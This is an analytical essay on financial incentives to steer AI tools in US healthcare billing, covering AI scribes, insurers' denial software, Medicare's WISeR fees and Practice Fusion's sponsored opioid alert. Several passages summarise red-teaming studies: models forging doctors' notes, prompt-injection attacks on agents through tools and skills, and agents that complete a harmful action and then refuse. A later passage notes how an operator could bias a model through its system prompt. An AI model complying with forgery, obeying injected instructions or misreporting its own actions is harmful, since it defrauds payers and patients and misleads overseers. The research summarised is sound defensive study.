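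The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that neither pays nor sends hospital bills, reached a similar conclusion about costs in October. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) says the institute's report includes a health system that took in $1,004 more per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 that the scribe company advertises. Revenue can rise because of higher codes, extra visits or fuller notes, so the increase is better evidence that the tools pay for themselves than that anyone is upcoding.

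Hughes (2026) reported in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* that Mehmet Oz, Medicare's administrator, thinks AI will "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, though he believes later savings will justify the increase.

### The hospitals' and vendors' reply

Hospitals say that their patients really are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simple cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The American Hospital Association supports this with a joint analysis in which hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. The association calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are, but it is an average of payment weights, which depend on the codes hospitals themselves assign. The index would rise just as much if hospitals coded the same patients as sicker, so the increase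 can't show whether patients' health has changed.

The move to outpatient care is a more serious explanation, because it would raise the share of complex stays without any change in coding. But it would have to have happened much faster at some hospitals than at others. Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. She said correct coding might explain some of the difference, but she thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

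The companies that make the tools argue that hospitals have under-documented illness for years and that software is correcting this. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that they blame the billing system for the cost. The argument is plausible because a tired doctor who treats a complication may well forget to record it in terms a coder can use, and the hospital then loses money it has earned.

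Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for people who work in health-care finance, told HFMA that the lack of a transfusion doesn't make a diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth false, because doctors often treat the condition with iron or observation. He is right, since American coding rules let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis that needed only evaluation or monitoring. But his point doesn't explain the audited charts, where most of the cases didn't meet the criteria for anaemia.

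A study by Trilliant Health, an advisory company, has the advantage of looking at hospitals and health systems known to use AI. It found that office visits at six large ones that had announced the adoption of ambient scribes shifted towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024. The national rules for coding office visits changed in 2021, so scribes can't explain the whole shift.

Trilliant thought fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated health systems. But a few products dominate the market for AI scribes, so a default that favours the higher billing code would raise bills at many hospitals without any conspiracy. Whether that would be fraud depends on what the people responsible knew, but payments would rise either way.

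Many diagnoses that raise payments are real but don't affect the patient's care. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, said in remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but some raise the payment without making a difference to care. A slightly low blood result, for example, can be genuine and need no action. Payers set the higher rates to cover the cost of sicker patients, but these diagnoses add no such cost. An audit that checks only whether diagnoses are true will pass all of them.

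Every party to this argument except the Peterson institute has a financial stake in the answer, or has clients who do. Insurers pay the bills, and publicising upcoding helps them justify automatic cuts to claims. Hospitals receive the payments, and vendors charge them for help collecting the money. Trilliant advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies. The American Hospital Association fairly points out that some insurers describe their members as sicker when the payments they receive depend on it, then object when hospitals do the same.

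### Data that would separate the two readings

An investigator would first need the date each hospital switched its software on, and ideally a record of later changes to the settings. If coding jumped at hundreds of hospitals just after each one's own start date, an ageing population could not be the reason. This would link the increase to the software but would not show whether the new diagnoses were justified, because software that catches missed diagnoses and software that adds unjustified ones would both produce a jump. The table lists evidence that could help show whether the diagnoses were justified.

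| What to examine | If the tools record real illness | If the tools inflate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests and other results for newly coded patients | Most meet the usual criteria for the diagnosis | Many fall short |
| Milder treatment, such as iron or repeat blood tests | Rises along with the codes | Stays about the same |
| Diagnoses that the tool recommends removing | It flags unsupported diagnoses as well as missing ones | It almost never suggests a removal |
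| Where the added diagnoses fall | In all kinds of charts, whether or not payment changes | Mostly in charts just short of a higher payment |

The first row matters most for anaemia. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says such diagnoses may rest on a single laboratory value, which software can find easily. Blood results would show whether the hospitals had more anaemic patients, started recording anaemia they used to overlook, or began counting borderline values. The last row needs careful interpretation, because an honest hospital with few coders would also have them start with the charts that affect payment.

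No one outside the hospitals has all of this data. Insurers hold the claims and can ask for some records, while hospitals hold the charts and their vendors often hold the software's logs. Trilliant pointed out that payers could check claims against the detailed notes that AI scribes leave. That helps only if the notes are accurate, which depends on the same software. In a convincing study, clinicians paid by neither hospitals nor insurers would read a random sample of charts without knowing which hospital each chart came from or whether that hospital was using AI at the time.

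### Two experiments on whether models resist

A commercial language model might refuse a provider's request to write false records. Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, tested whether models refuse such requests, using doctors' notes that excuse people from work or school. They took ten templates from the web and prepared each as an image, a PDF and plain text. They asked three commercial models to replace one detail, such as the patient's name, the doctor, the date or the diagnosis. Varying the wording and the replacement values brought the total to 2,100 requests per model.

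| Model | Refused overall | Refused with images | Refused with PDFs | Refused with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1.5 | 3.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 100% | 91.1% | 7.0% |

Calling the file a doctor's note made little difference, but the format mattered a great deal for Claude, which refused every image request and nearly always complied when the same note was provided as text. Models that complied did not always produce a usable forgery. GPT-image-1.5 made the requested change correctly in 94.7 percent of images but altered something else in a third of them, and Gemini made only 36.6 percent of its image changes correctly.

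The researchers then showed 116 people a mix of original notes and altered ones in which the researchers had found no mistakes. The participants, acting as teaching assistants checking students' excuses, flagged 36 percent of the altered notes as suspicious and about 44 percent of the originals (calculated from the published totals). The originals were templates, some with placeholder names such as John Doe, which may have made them look less genuine than the altered notes.

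These results carry over to billing only in part. An honest office might ask to change a name on a template, so the request gave little sign of fraud, and none of the notes supported a claim for payment. All three companies have since released newer models. But hospital records reach coding software mostly as text, the format in which even the most cautious of the three models almost always complied. The differences between models also matter, because a buyer can choose one that doesn't refuse.

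The second experiment tested agents, which are language models that can operate other software and carry out a task in several steps. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 fields of work. An automated attacker tried different manipulations on a stand-in agent, improved the ones that failed and kept those that worked. People reviewed the attacks before the researchers used them on other agents. The finished set had 3,876 attack tasks, and for each one a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place in the simulated system.

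In one group of tests, an outsider hid instructions in something an innocent user's agent used. Agents built with Google's development kit did worst, with 55.7 percent of attacks succeeding. In the other group, the user gave the harmful order, and OpenClaw running the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst, with 59.6 percent succeeding. Claude Code was the most resistant agent overall, but about a quarter of the attacks on it still succeeded. These rates are for a persistent attacker with well-prepared methods, so a clumsy attacker would probably succeed less often.

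Chen and colleagues found that the instructions worked more often when they placed them in an agent's tools or "skills" (stored procedures for doing a task) than in the messages and documents the agent read. This is the most useful result for billing because the hospital and its vendor supply the tools and skills used in its billing department. They already control the channel through which agents are most easily led, while an outsider would have to break into it.

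Some agents also carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards. An assessor who reads only an agent's replies could conclude from the refusal that nothing had happened, so checking the record of the agent's actions is safer.

### Why a provider has little reason to poison a model

A hospital that wants to bill more could in principle corrupt the data its coding model learns from. It would need access to the vendor's training process and the skill to produce errors that raise bills, and the vendor's next update might remove the effect. Anyone who uncovered the scheme would also have clear evidence of intent.

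The hospital has much easier options. It can buy the product that finds the most billable diagnoses, or lower the confidence level at which the software suggests one. It can have the software look for missing diagnoses but never for unsupported ones. It can also coach doctors on what to say aloud while the scribe is listening. Each of these has an innocent explanation, which makes intent hard to prove. In this threat model they count as steering, and coaching counts as input manipulation when it produces false statements. The hospital already has the access it needs for both.

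Somebody who had no part in the decision may then be held responsible. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, reports that the doctor who signs an AI-drafted note almost always carries the liability for it, while vendors usually limit their own liability by contract. One evaluation he cites found invented content in 11.5 percent of notes that physicians had already reviewed, although 94.7 percent of notes had no significant errors. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that anyone reads the fiftieth note closely after 49 good ones. Hundreds of honest doctors could therefore sign notes affected by a slanted setting without noticing.

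A Medicare Advantage plan is in a similar position with software that searches its members' charts for diagnoses. The plan usually doesn't write those charts, so it also needs clinicians to accept the diagnoses. The allegations against Kaiser concern pressure on clinicians to do so. A plan can easily apply that pressure when it owns the medical practice or shares its revenue with the doctors.

Providers who don't control the software's settings can manipulate it only through its inputs. A doctor in a large group can't change the settings of the group's AI scribe, but can describe a patient as sicker than she is. Similarly, a hospital can't configure an insurer's claim-review program, but it writes the claims and records the program reviews. If providers ever adopt more technical forms of input manipulation, they will most likely use them against programs like this, which someone else has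 set up to reduce their payments.

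## Insurers and contractors that gain from denials

When an insurer reviews claims with software, the insurer or a contractor it hires chooses the rules and cut-offs, so the insurer has no reason to hack the software. Refusing a claim saves the insurer money. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, write that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage. Most of the best-known accusations remain unproven. The motive is easier to establish, because it follows from how appeals work and, in one Medicare programme, from a published payment formula.

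### Why a denial pays even when an appeal would reverse it

An insurer that loses an appeal pays the bill it should have paid in the first place, usually with no penalty. If nobody appeals, it keeps the whole amount. Its average gain from a denial is therefore

gain = c × (1 − a × w) − a × k

where c is the cost of the care, a is the share of denials that people appeal, w is the share of appeals they win, and k is what the insurer spends on handling an appeal.

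If an insurer denied care costing $2,000 in each of 1,000 cases, it would initially save $2 million. According to the PHTI report, patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. The research group KFF calculated the same rates from insurers' filings for 2023. At those rates, patients and doctors would appeal 120 of the denials and win 98. The insurer would pay about $197,000 for the cases it lost and $24,000 to handle the appeals, assuming each appeal costs $200. It would keep about $1.78 million.

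Even a denial that is certain to lose on appeal can pay. With w set to 1, it makes money on average as long as

a < c / (c + k)

An insurer would lose money by wrongly denying the $2,000 treatment only if more than 91 percent of patients appealed. A fine for each reversed denial would reduce the insurer's gain, but at an appeal rate of 12 percent the fine would have to be about $14,500 to remove it. For a $150 test, the break-even appeal rate falls to 43 percent, but few people will appeal over that amount.

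The $1.78 million is an upper estimate. Some doctors get a denied request approved by resubmitting it, without a formal appeal, and some patients receive a substitute that the insurer must also cover. If everyone who didn't win an appeal got a $1,200 substitute, the insurer would keep only about $700,000. Untreated patients may also need hospital care later. Federal law requires Medicare Advantage plans to spend at least 85 percent of their revenue on care and quality improvement, so a plan close to that minimum can't keep much more. In commercial insurance, large employers often pay the claims themselves and hire an insurer to process them. The employer then gets the saving, and the insurer benefits only indirectly, for instance by keeping the contract.

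### A forecast of nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth

Many older patients need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth managed this care for its Medicare Advantage members through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, uses the records of earlier patients to forecast how long a new patient will need care. A proposed class action from 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using the program to deny care that its members' policies covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

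The suit followed an investigation by the news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT cited internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, employees could barely extend a stay when someone recovered slowly. If it applied to the average across patients, they could let one patient stay longer only by sending another home sooner. Managers could have loosened or tightened the goal without changing the model. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the average stay would not have protected a patient who needed longer.

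The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The plaintiffs say in their complaint that patients win more than 90 percent of appeals against these denials. Like the 82 percent for Medicare Advantage as a whole, that rate covers only the denials that people chose to appeal. The denial rate is a better measure of the change. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by a Senate investigations subcommittee, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The rise is consistent with the accusation, but nH Predict may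 not have caused it, because the insurer changed other parts of its review process in the same years.

A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025. In March 2026 the court granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must disclose internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The allegations remain unproven, and in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, as the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) sets out.

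### Batch denials at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that when the diagnosis wasn't on the list, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

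Cigna controls the list and can add or remove pairings at any time. Most of the tests and treatments on it cost a few hundred dollars. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. With so few appeals, even a poor list would save the company money.

Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it can't deny anybody care because the review happens after treatment. A denial at that stage can't take away treatment already given, but it may leave the patient with the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the system to continue, which was the last widely reported ruling. Cigna has acknowledged that the system exists, but the claim that its doctors unlawfully failed to review the cases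 is an allegation.

### WISeR, where Medicare pays for refusals

In January 2026 Medicare began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot programme that brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* lists the contractors, one technology company for each state. Providers may skip the request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

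The contractors' fee appears in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the federal agency that runs Medicare. For each refused request that qualifies,

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the service. The discount removes the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing as unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier ranges from 90 to 100 percent. If the benchmark were $4,000 and the discount 10 percent, the contractor would earn $900 for a refusal if its quality score was high, $810 if it was low, and nothing for an approval.

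According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, CMS believes WISeR's payment method won't encourage contractors to deny requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the agency's reasons. A licensed clinician must review every denial, and CMS audits the decisions. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the contractor's expense. A contractor gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.

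These safeguards make careless refusals less profitable, but they have gaps. Assuming a review costs $50, one $900 fee pays for 18 reviews. A successful resubmission cancels the fee only if the provider sends it within 120 days of the first decision. An appeal is possible only after Medicare has denied a claim, so someone must first provide the treatment and bill for it. The contractor keeps the fee if the patient gives up after the refusal.

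The exemption for reliable providers can give the contractor a financial reason to refuse requests. A provider that submits at least ten requests and has 90 percent of them approved can skip the reviews, and the contractor then earns no fees from that provider's requests. If a doctor submits exactly ten requests, a second refusal prevents the exemption. This incentive may be weak, because the contractor would also save the cost of reviewing an exempt doctor's requests, and nobody has shown that a contractor acted on it.

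The best measurement so far comes from a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. The table shows the change in use during the pilot's first six months.

| Service | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
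| Services that Medicare planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

The small change in the last row suggests that the reviews caused most of the drop. The data include patients with other kinds of insurance, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may be larger. But the effect faded in the second quarter, and Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful.

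Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites the Washington Post's finding that contractors in Texas approved about 62 percent of requests at first, and 84 percent in total after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that failed the first step. That would be acceptable if the software were meant to pass every doubtful case to a person, but very poor if it were meant to decide those cases itself.

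CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, though it was supposed to answer within three days. CMS told the Washington contractor that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions". The companies that replied blamed a rushed start.

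Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says that records released to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that sued for them, show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson notes that the CMS letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state said in a survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hospitals have an interest in ending the pilot, but delays of that length are easy to check.

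WISeR's fee is public record, but improper refusals made to earn it are only alleged. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. In November the programme was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. A House committee has already approved a ban on funding the programme.

### Settings that steer a review tool

In all three cases, the people in charge could have produced more denials without changing the model's weights or training data. The table lists five ordinary settings that can increase denials, each of which also has an honest use.

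| Setting | How it can favour refusal | Honest reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Only requests with very high scores pass automatically | A person should check doubtful cases |
| Criteria document | It demands more proof of need than good practice does | It limits tests that rarely find anything |
| Default for missing information | The tool refuses instead of asking for the missing item | Incomplete files would otherwise pile up |
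| Reviewer quota | Clinicians have no time to disagree with the tool | Patients need quick answers |
| Contractor's fee | The reviewer earns more by refusing | It rewards finding waste |

Humpherys and Jones use their patient with chest discomfort to show how much the criteria document and the default for missing information can matter. Suppose an insurer covers a scan when the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2 percent. Her risk is 5.6 percent, so the insurer should approve the scan. If the criteria document instead requires a serious cause to be more likely than not, the tool refuses the scan, because the combined probability of the serious causes is only 30 percent.

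Now suppose that the doctor's request lists only the two harmless causes, reflux and muscle pain, with a combined probability of 70 percent. A program that rescales those two to 100 percent treats the dangerous causes as impossible and calculates a risk of 0.1 percent. A program that keeps the missing 30 percent, and assumes that unlisted causes carry a risk between 10 and 50 percent, calculates a total risk between 3.1 and 15.1 percent, so it can approve the scan without more information. The programs differ only in how the operator set them to handle missing information.

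In WISeR, this default affects the contractor's fee. A contractor earns nothing if it dismisses an incomplete request, but it can earn the full fee if it refuses the request as unsupported, provided the request has the basic data CMS needs to calculate the payment. Anyone checking a contractor should therefore look at how often it refuses requests it could have dismissed.

The fee may also affect which services a contractor examines most closely. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover chronic wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the pilot, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. A contractor that earns a quarter of the spending it averts has the most to gain from refusing these treatments, as does Medicare if the spending is wasteful. The regional contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims are reimbursed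 for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such reason to prefer a refusal.

### Telling a faulty tool from a slanted one

A tool can refuse too much care by accident. If an insurer trains it on past decisions by reviewers who were too strict, the tool will learn to be too strict, and most of its errors will be wrongful refusals. A one-sided error rate is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but not proof of it.

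The pattern of errors across services is more informative. If wrongful refusals become more common as the price of a service rises, or are most common where few people appeal, money is a more likely explanation than poor data. An investigator would need independent clinicians to review a sample of approvals as well as refusals, because appeals can reveal errors only in refusals.

The strongest evidence would be the operator's own records. A log of settings changes would show when a cut-off moved, who asked for the change and what reason they gave. A forecast of savings attached to a new rule doesn't prove bad faith, since insurers have to budget, but a forecast of how few patients will appeal is harder to explain on medical grounds. An insurer that leaves a rule in place after losing most appeals over it is knowingly keeping an error.

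Outsiders rarely see such records, so the document order against UnitedHealth could matter even if the plaintiffs lose. For WISeR, a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) requests figures including the number of approvals, refusals and dismissals, the main reasons for dismissal, and the share of refusals that people appeal and reverse. These figures would reveal an unusual contractor but couldn't show whether its refusals were wrong. EFF, which sued for the WISeR records, notes that little is known about the contractors' AI systems.

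### Software on both sides

Hospitals have their own software for fighting denials. CommonSpirit, a large hospital chain, put its initial prior authorization denials at $3 billion in billed charges, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*. Billed charges are list prices, and insurers normally pay much less.

Lodhiya and McManus (2026), in *Pattern Intelligence*, describe a program that groups claims by how insurers handled them, so that hospital staff can appeal similar denials together. Both work for the company that sells it. At one client with about 157,000 claims, the program flagged 55,648 as denied, underpaid or otherwise unusual, with $9.63 million in possible recoveries. Most of that money was in denials that resembled no others, and only $1.33 million was in groups clear enough for staff to act on. The company did not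 track how much the hospital recovered.

Language models can also write prior authorization requests. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models write letters for 45 invented patients without giving the models the insurers' criteria. All three averaged more than 97 percent on a scoring scheme that mostly measured medical content. But the letters often lacked billing codes or didn't say how long the authorization should last. An insurer whose tool refuses incomplete requests could reject such a letter even though its medical argument is sound.

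Nobody knows where this contest will lead. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, offer a model of it in an appendix to a paper about AI agents in financial markets. They call the general level of billing S and the level that the care actually justifies F. In each period, the average action of all the tools moves S. Hospitals' tools push it up and insurers' tools push it down. Each tool's action has two parts:

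action = λ × (F − S) + r

The first part corrects a real error, such as a missed diagnosis or an inflated claim. The second, r, is everything else the tool does, such as exploiting a vague billing rule or refusing claims that merely look suspicious. If N tools have an r with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as the number of tools grows, because independent quirks cancel out, but the second does not. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, a hundred tools have a combined variance of about 0.31, compared with 0.01 if they were independent, and adding thousands more would barely reduce it.

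Ross and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Insurers' tools learn from claims that hospitals' tools wrote and become more aggressive when those claims exploit the rules, and hospitals' tools then adapt. More capable models would be better at making honest corrections but would also find more loopholes, so bills, denials and paperwork could all grow while each tool scored well on its own tests.

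The argument assumes a single correct level of billing, which hospitals and insurers have never agreed on. It also assumes that tools on the same side behave similarly, which is plausible when a few suppliers dominate the market. The equations define r as averaging zero, so they describe shared swings around the correct level but leave out a constant bias towards higher bills or more refusals, which is what a financial motive would produce. Using one overall level also means that overbilling for some patients and wrongful denials for others could cancel out and make S look correct.

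Ross and colleagues have not tested the model on billing data. Their experiments simulated a market with a single asset, where no group of agents was assigned to resist another, so they didn't test the feedback loop either. They found that leftover behaviour was more strongly correlated among more capable models, and that whether models came from the same company made no significant difference. They leave open whether this applies in other fields, but if it holds in billing, hospitals and insurers couldn't rely on changing suppliers to make their tools' mistakes independent.

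### Rules on automated denial

Medicare Advantage plans must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. Humpherys and Jones cite 2024 CMS guidance that lets an algorithm assist with that judgement but not replace it. A plan may therefore use a forecast like nH Predict's, but it may not end a patient's care just because the forecast number of days has run out.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for state-regulated insurers. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool must use the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data. Washington, Texas and Arizona also bar denials by AI alone, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. All three are WISeR states, but state insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare,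 where CMS itself requires clinician review. States also generally can't regulate health plans in which employers pay their workers' claims themselves.

A delayed decision can discourage patients as effectively as a denial. Undark (2026) reports that time limits for prior authorization decisions took effect in January for most publicly funded health plans. These limits stop insurers from leaving requests unanswered, but they also give insurers a defensible reason to make reviewers work quickly.

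The human-review rules say little about what a review must involve. A clinician may see the software's recommendation before reading the chart, and may have a daily target for cases finished. Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx denial, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have allowed all 300,000. A rule requiring individual judgement is harder to satisfy in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator can enforce it only if the insurer records how long the doctor spent and which documents they opened.

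## Drug and device companies that pay those who run the tools

A drug company usually has no access to the software doctors use to choose treatments, but it can pay someone who has it. The clearest admitted case predates today's language models and involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020), the company supported itself with drug advertising.

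### Practice Fusion's pain alert

In 2013, Practice Fusion began talks with an opioid maker about putting an alert in its software. Practice Fusion admitted the facts of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), as part of an agreement that deferred its prosecution. The court papers call the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X", and Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

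Purdue and Practice Fusion first discussed an alert that would screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the public learned about addiction. Practice Fusion offered an alert based on Purdue's sales goals for its extended-release opioids, which last longer than immediate-release ones and are more dangerous. Those goals included reaching patients who had never taken an opioid and switching others from immediate-release drugs.

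Practice Fusion's staff calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. They planned to explain this return on investment in person, and one employee wrote, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal." They added a research study to the proposal, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, including $815,100 for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past records.

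Purdue's marketers reviewed the drafts and asked for a mention of extended-release opioids in the treatment plan. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had little familiarity with treating pain, approved it. The finished program went live in July 2016 and had three parts:

1. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score.
2. If a patient had scored 4 or more out of 10 at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
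3. It then asked for a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioid therapy, "short-acting, long-acting/extended release".

The menu conflicted with federal advice in a way that a non-specialist could easily miss. Four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain, to start any opioid in its immediate-release form, and to keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain. Staff at both companies had read this advice, but the menu still offered extended-release opioids on equal terms with everything else, even for patients with milder pain or no previous opioid use. The companies had taken most of the menu from a medical journal article that wasn't meant as treatment guidance, added opioids, and left out the article's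 advice on preventing misuse.

The menu named no brand, so a check for product names would have found nothing wrong. Purdue didn't need its brand named because, by its own account, it had 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. That December, a Purdue lawyer considered pausing the program because it hadn't had a proper legal review, but it continued until spring 2019 and produced about 230 million alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice statement, clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the software alerted doctors whose patients reported pain, and those doctors would have prescribed more opioids anyway, so the comparison can't show how many prescriptions the alert caused. The payment,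 its purpose and the sponsor's part in the design are admitted, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

### What the deal cost each side

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

| Part | Amount | Conduct it covers | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25.4 million | The opioid alert | Admitted |
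| Forfeiture | Nearly $1 million | The opioid alert | Admitted |
| Civil settlements | About $118.6 million | The opioid alert, 13 other sponsored alerts, and false claims about the software's features | Alleged, except for the facts admitted in the criminal case |

Practice Fusion earned $959,700 from the deal and paid $145 million after it was caught. On those figures, the deal made sense only if the company put its chance of detection below about 1 in 150.

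That figure is too low for the opioid alert alone, because the civil settlements also covered other conduct, which may have added a lot to the total. ICD10monitor notes that another records company, Greenway Health, had paid $57.25 million in a case about false certification of its software. If we count only the criminal penalties, the break-even chance rises to 3.6 percent. The right figure lies between the two, and at either one the deal would be a poor bet for a company that expected regulators to investigate.

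The people who made the deal didn't pay for it, however. Practice Fusion gave one employee a commission for closing the sale, and a colleague wrote that the company urgently needed revenue. Allscripts, another records company, bought Practice Fusion in 2018 and recorded the $145 million charge the following year.

Purdue stood to gain much more. Its projected revenue minus the $959,700 fee was between $7.5 million and $10.3 million, ignoring the cost of making and selling the drugs. If Purdue had expected a $145 million penalty of its own, the deal would still have been profitable at any chance of detection below 5 to 7 percent. If a sponsor thought the chance was only 1 percent, it would have taken a penalty of at least $750 million to deter it.

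In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal felonies, one of which was conspiring to pay kickbacks to Practice Fusion. Purdue was already in bankruptcy, and the plea covered far more than the alert, so its penalty can't be used in the formula.

The agreement with Practice Fusion also required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before it went live. In 2022 prosecutors alleged that the company had denied this overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, then failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion disputed that it had broken the agreement, but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

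### What a language model changes

Every doctor who opened Practice Fusion's menu saw the same nine entries, which an expert could compare with the guidelines. The operator of a language model can favour a drug without a menu, by adding one line to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or by changing the rule that ranks the articles the model looks up. The operator can also limit the preference to certain patients, such as those whose insurance covers the drug. Each doctor then sees a single answer, which may be defensible for that patient.

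The Justice Department alleged that Practice Fusion let sponsors help choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that triggered it and in some cases write its text. The operator of a language model could sell the same kinds of influence by changing which sources the model consults, when it favours one drug over another and how it describes them.

The preference could be very weak and still be profitable. To meet Practice Fusion's projection of 2,777 additional patients, the alert had to change treatment for only about one in 2,700 of the 7.5 million patients it reached in its first five months. A hospital that tested a tool with a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss an effect that small.

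Ordinary accuracy tests may not help either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include adverts in their answers lowered their scores by only about 2 percent on some benchmarks. Investigators with legal powers could still look for contracts, emails and sales projections, the kind of evidence that fills the Practice Fusion papers. A hospital would lose more than investigators would, because it could at least have examined the old alert.

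### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

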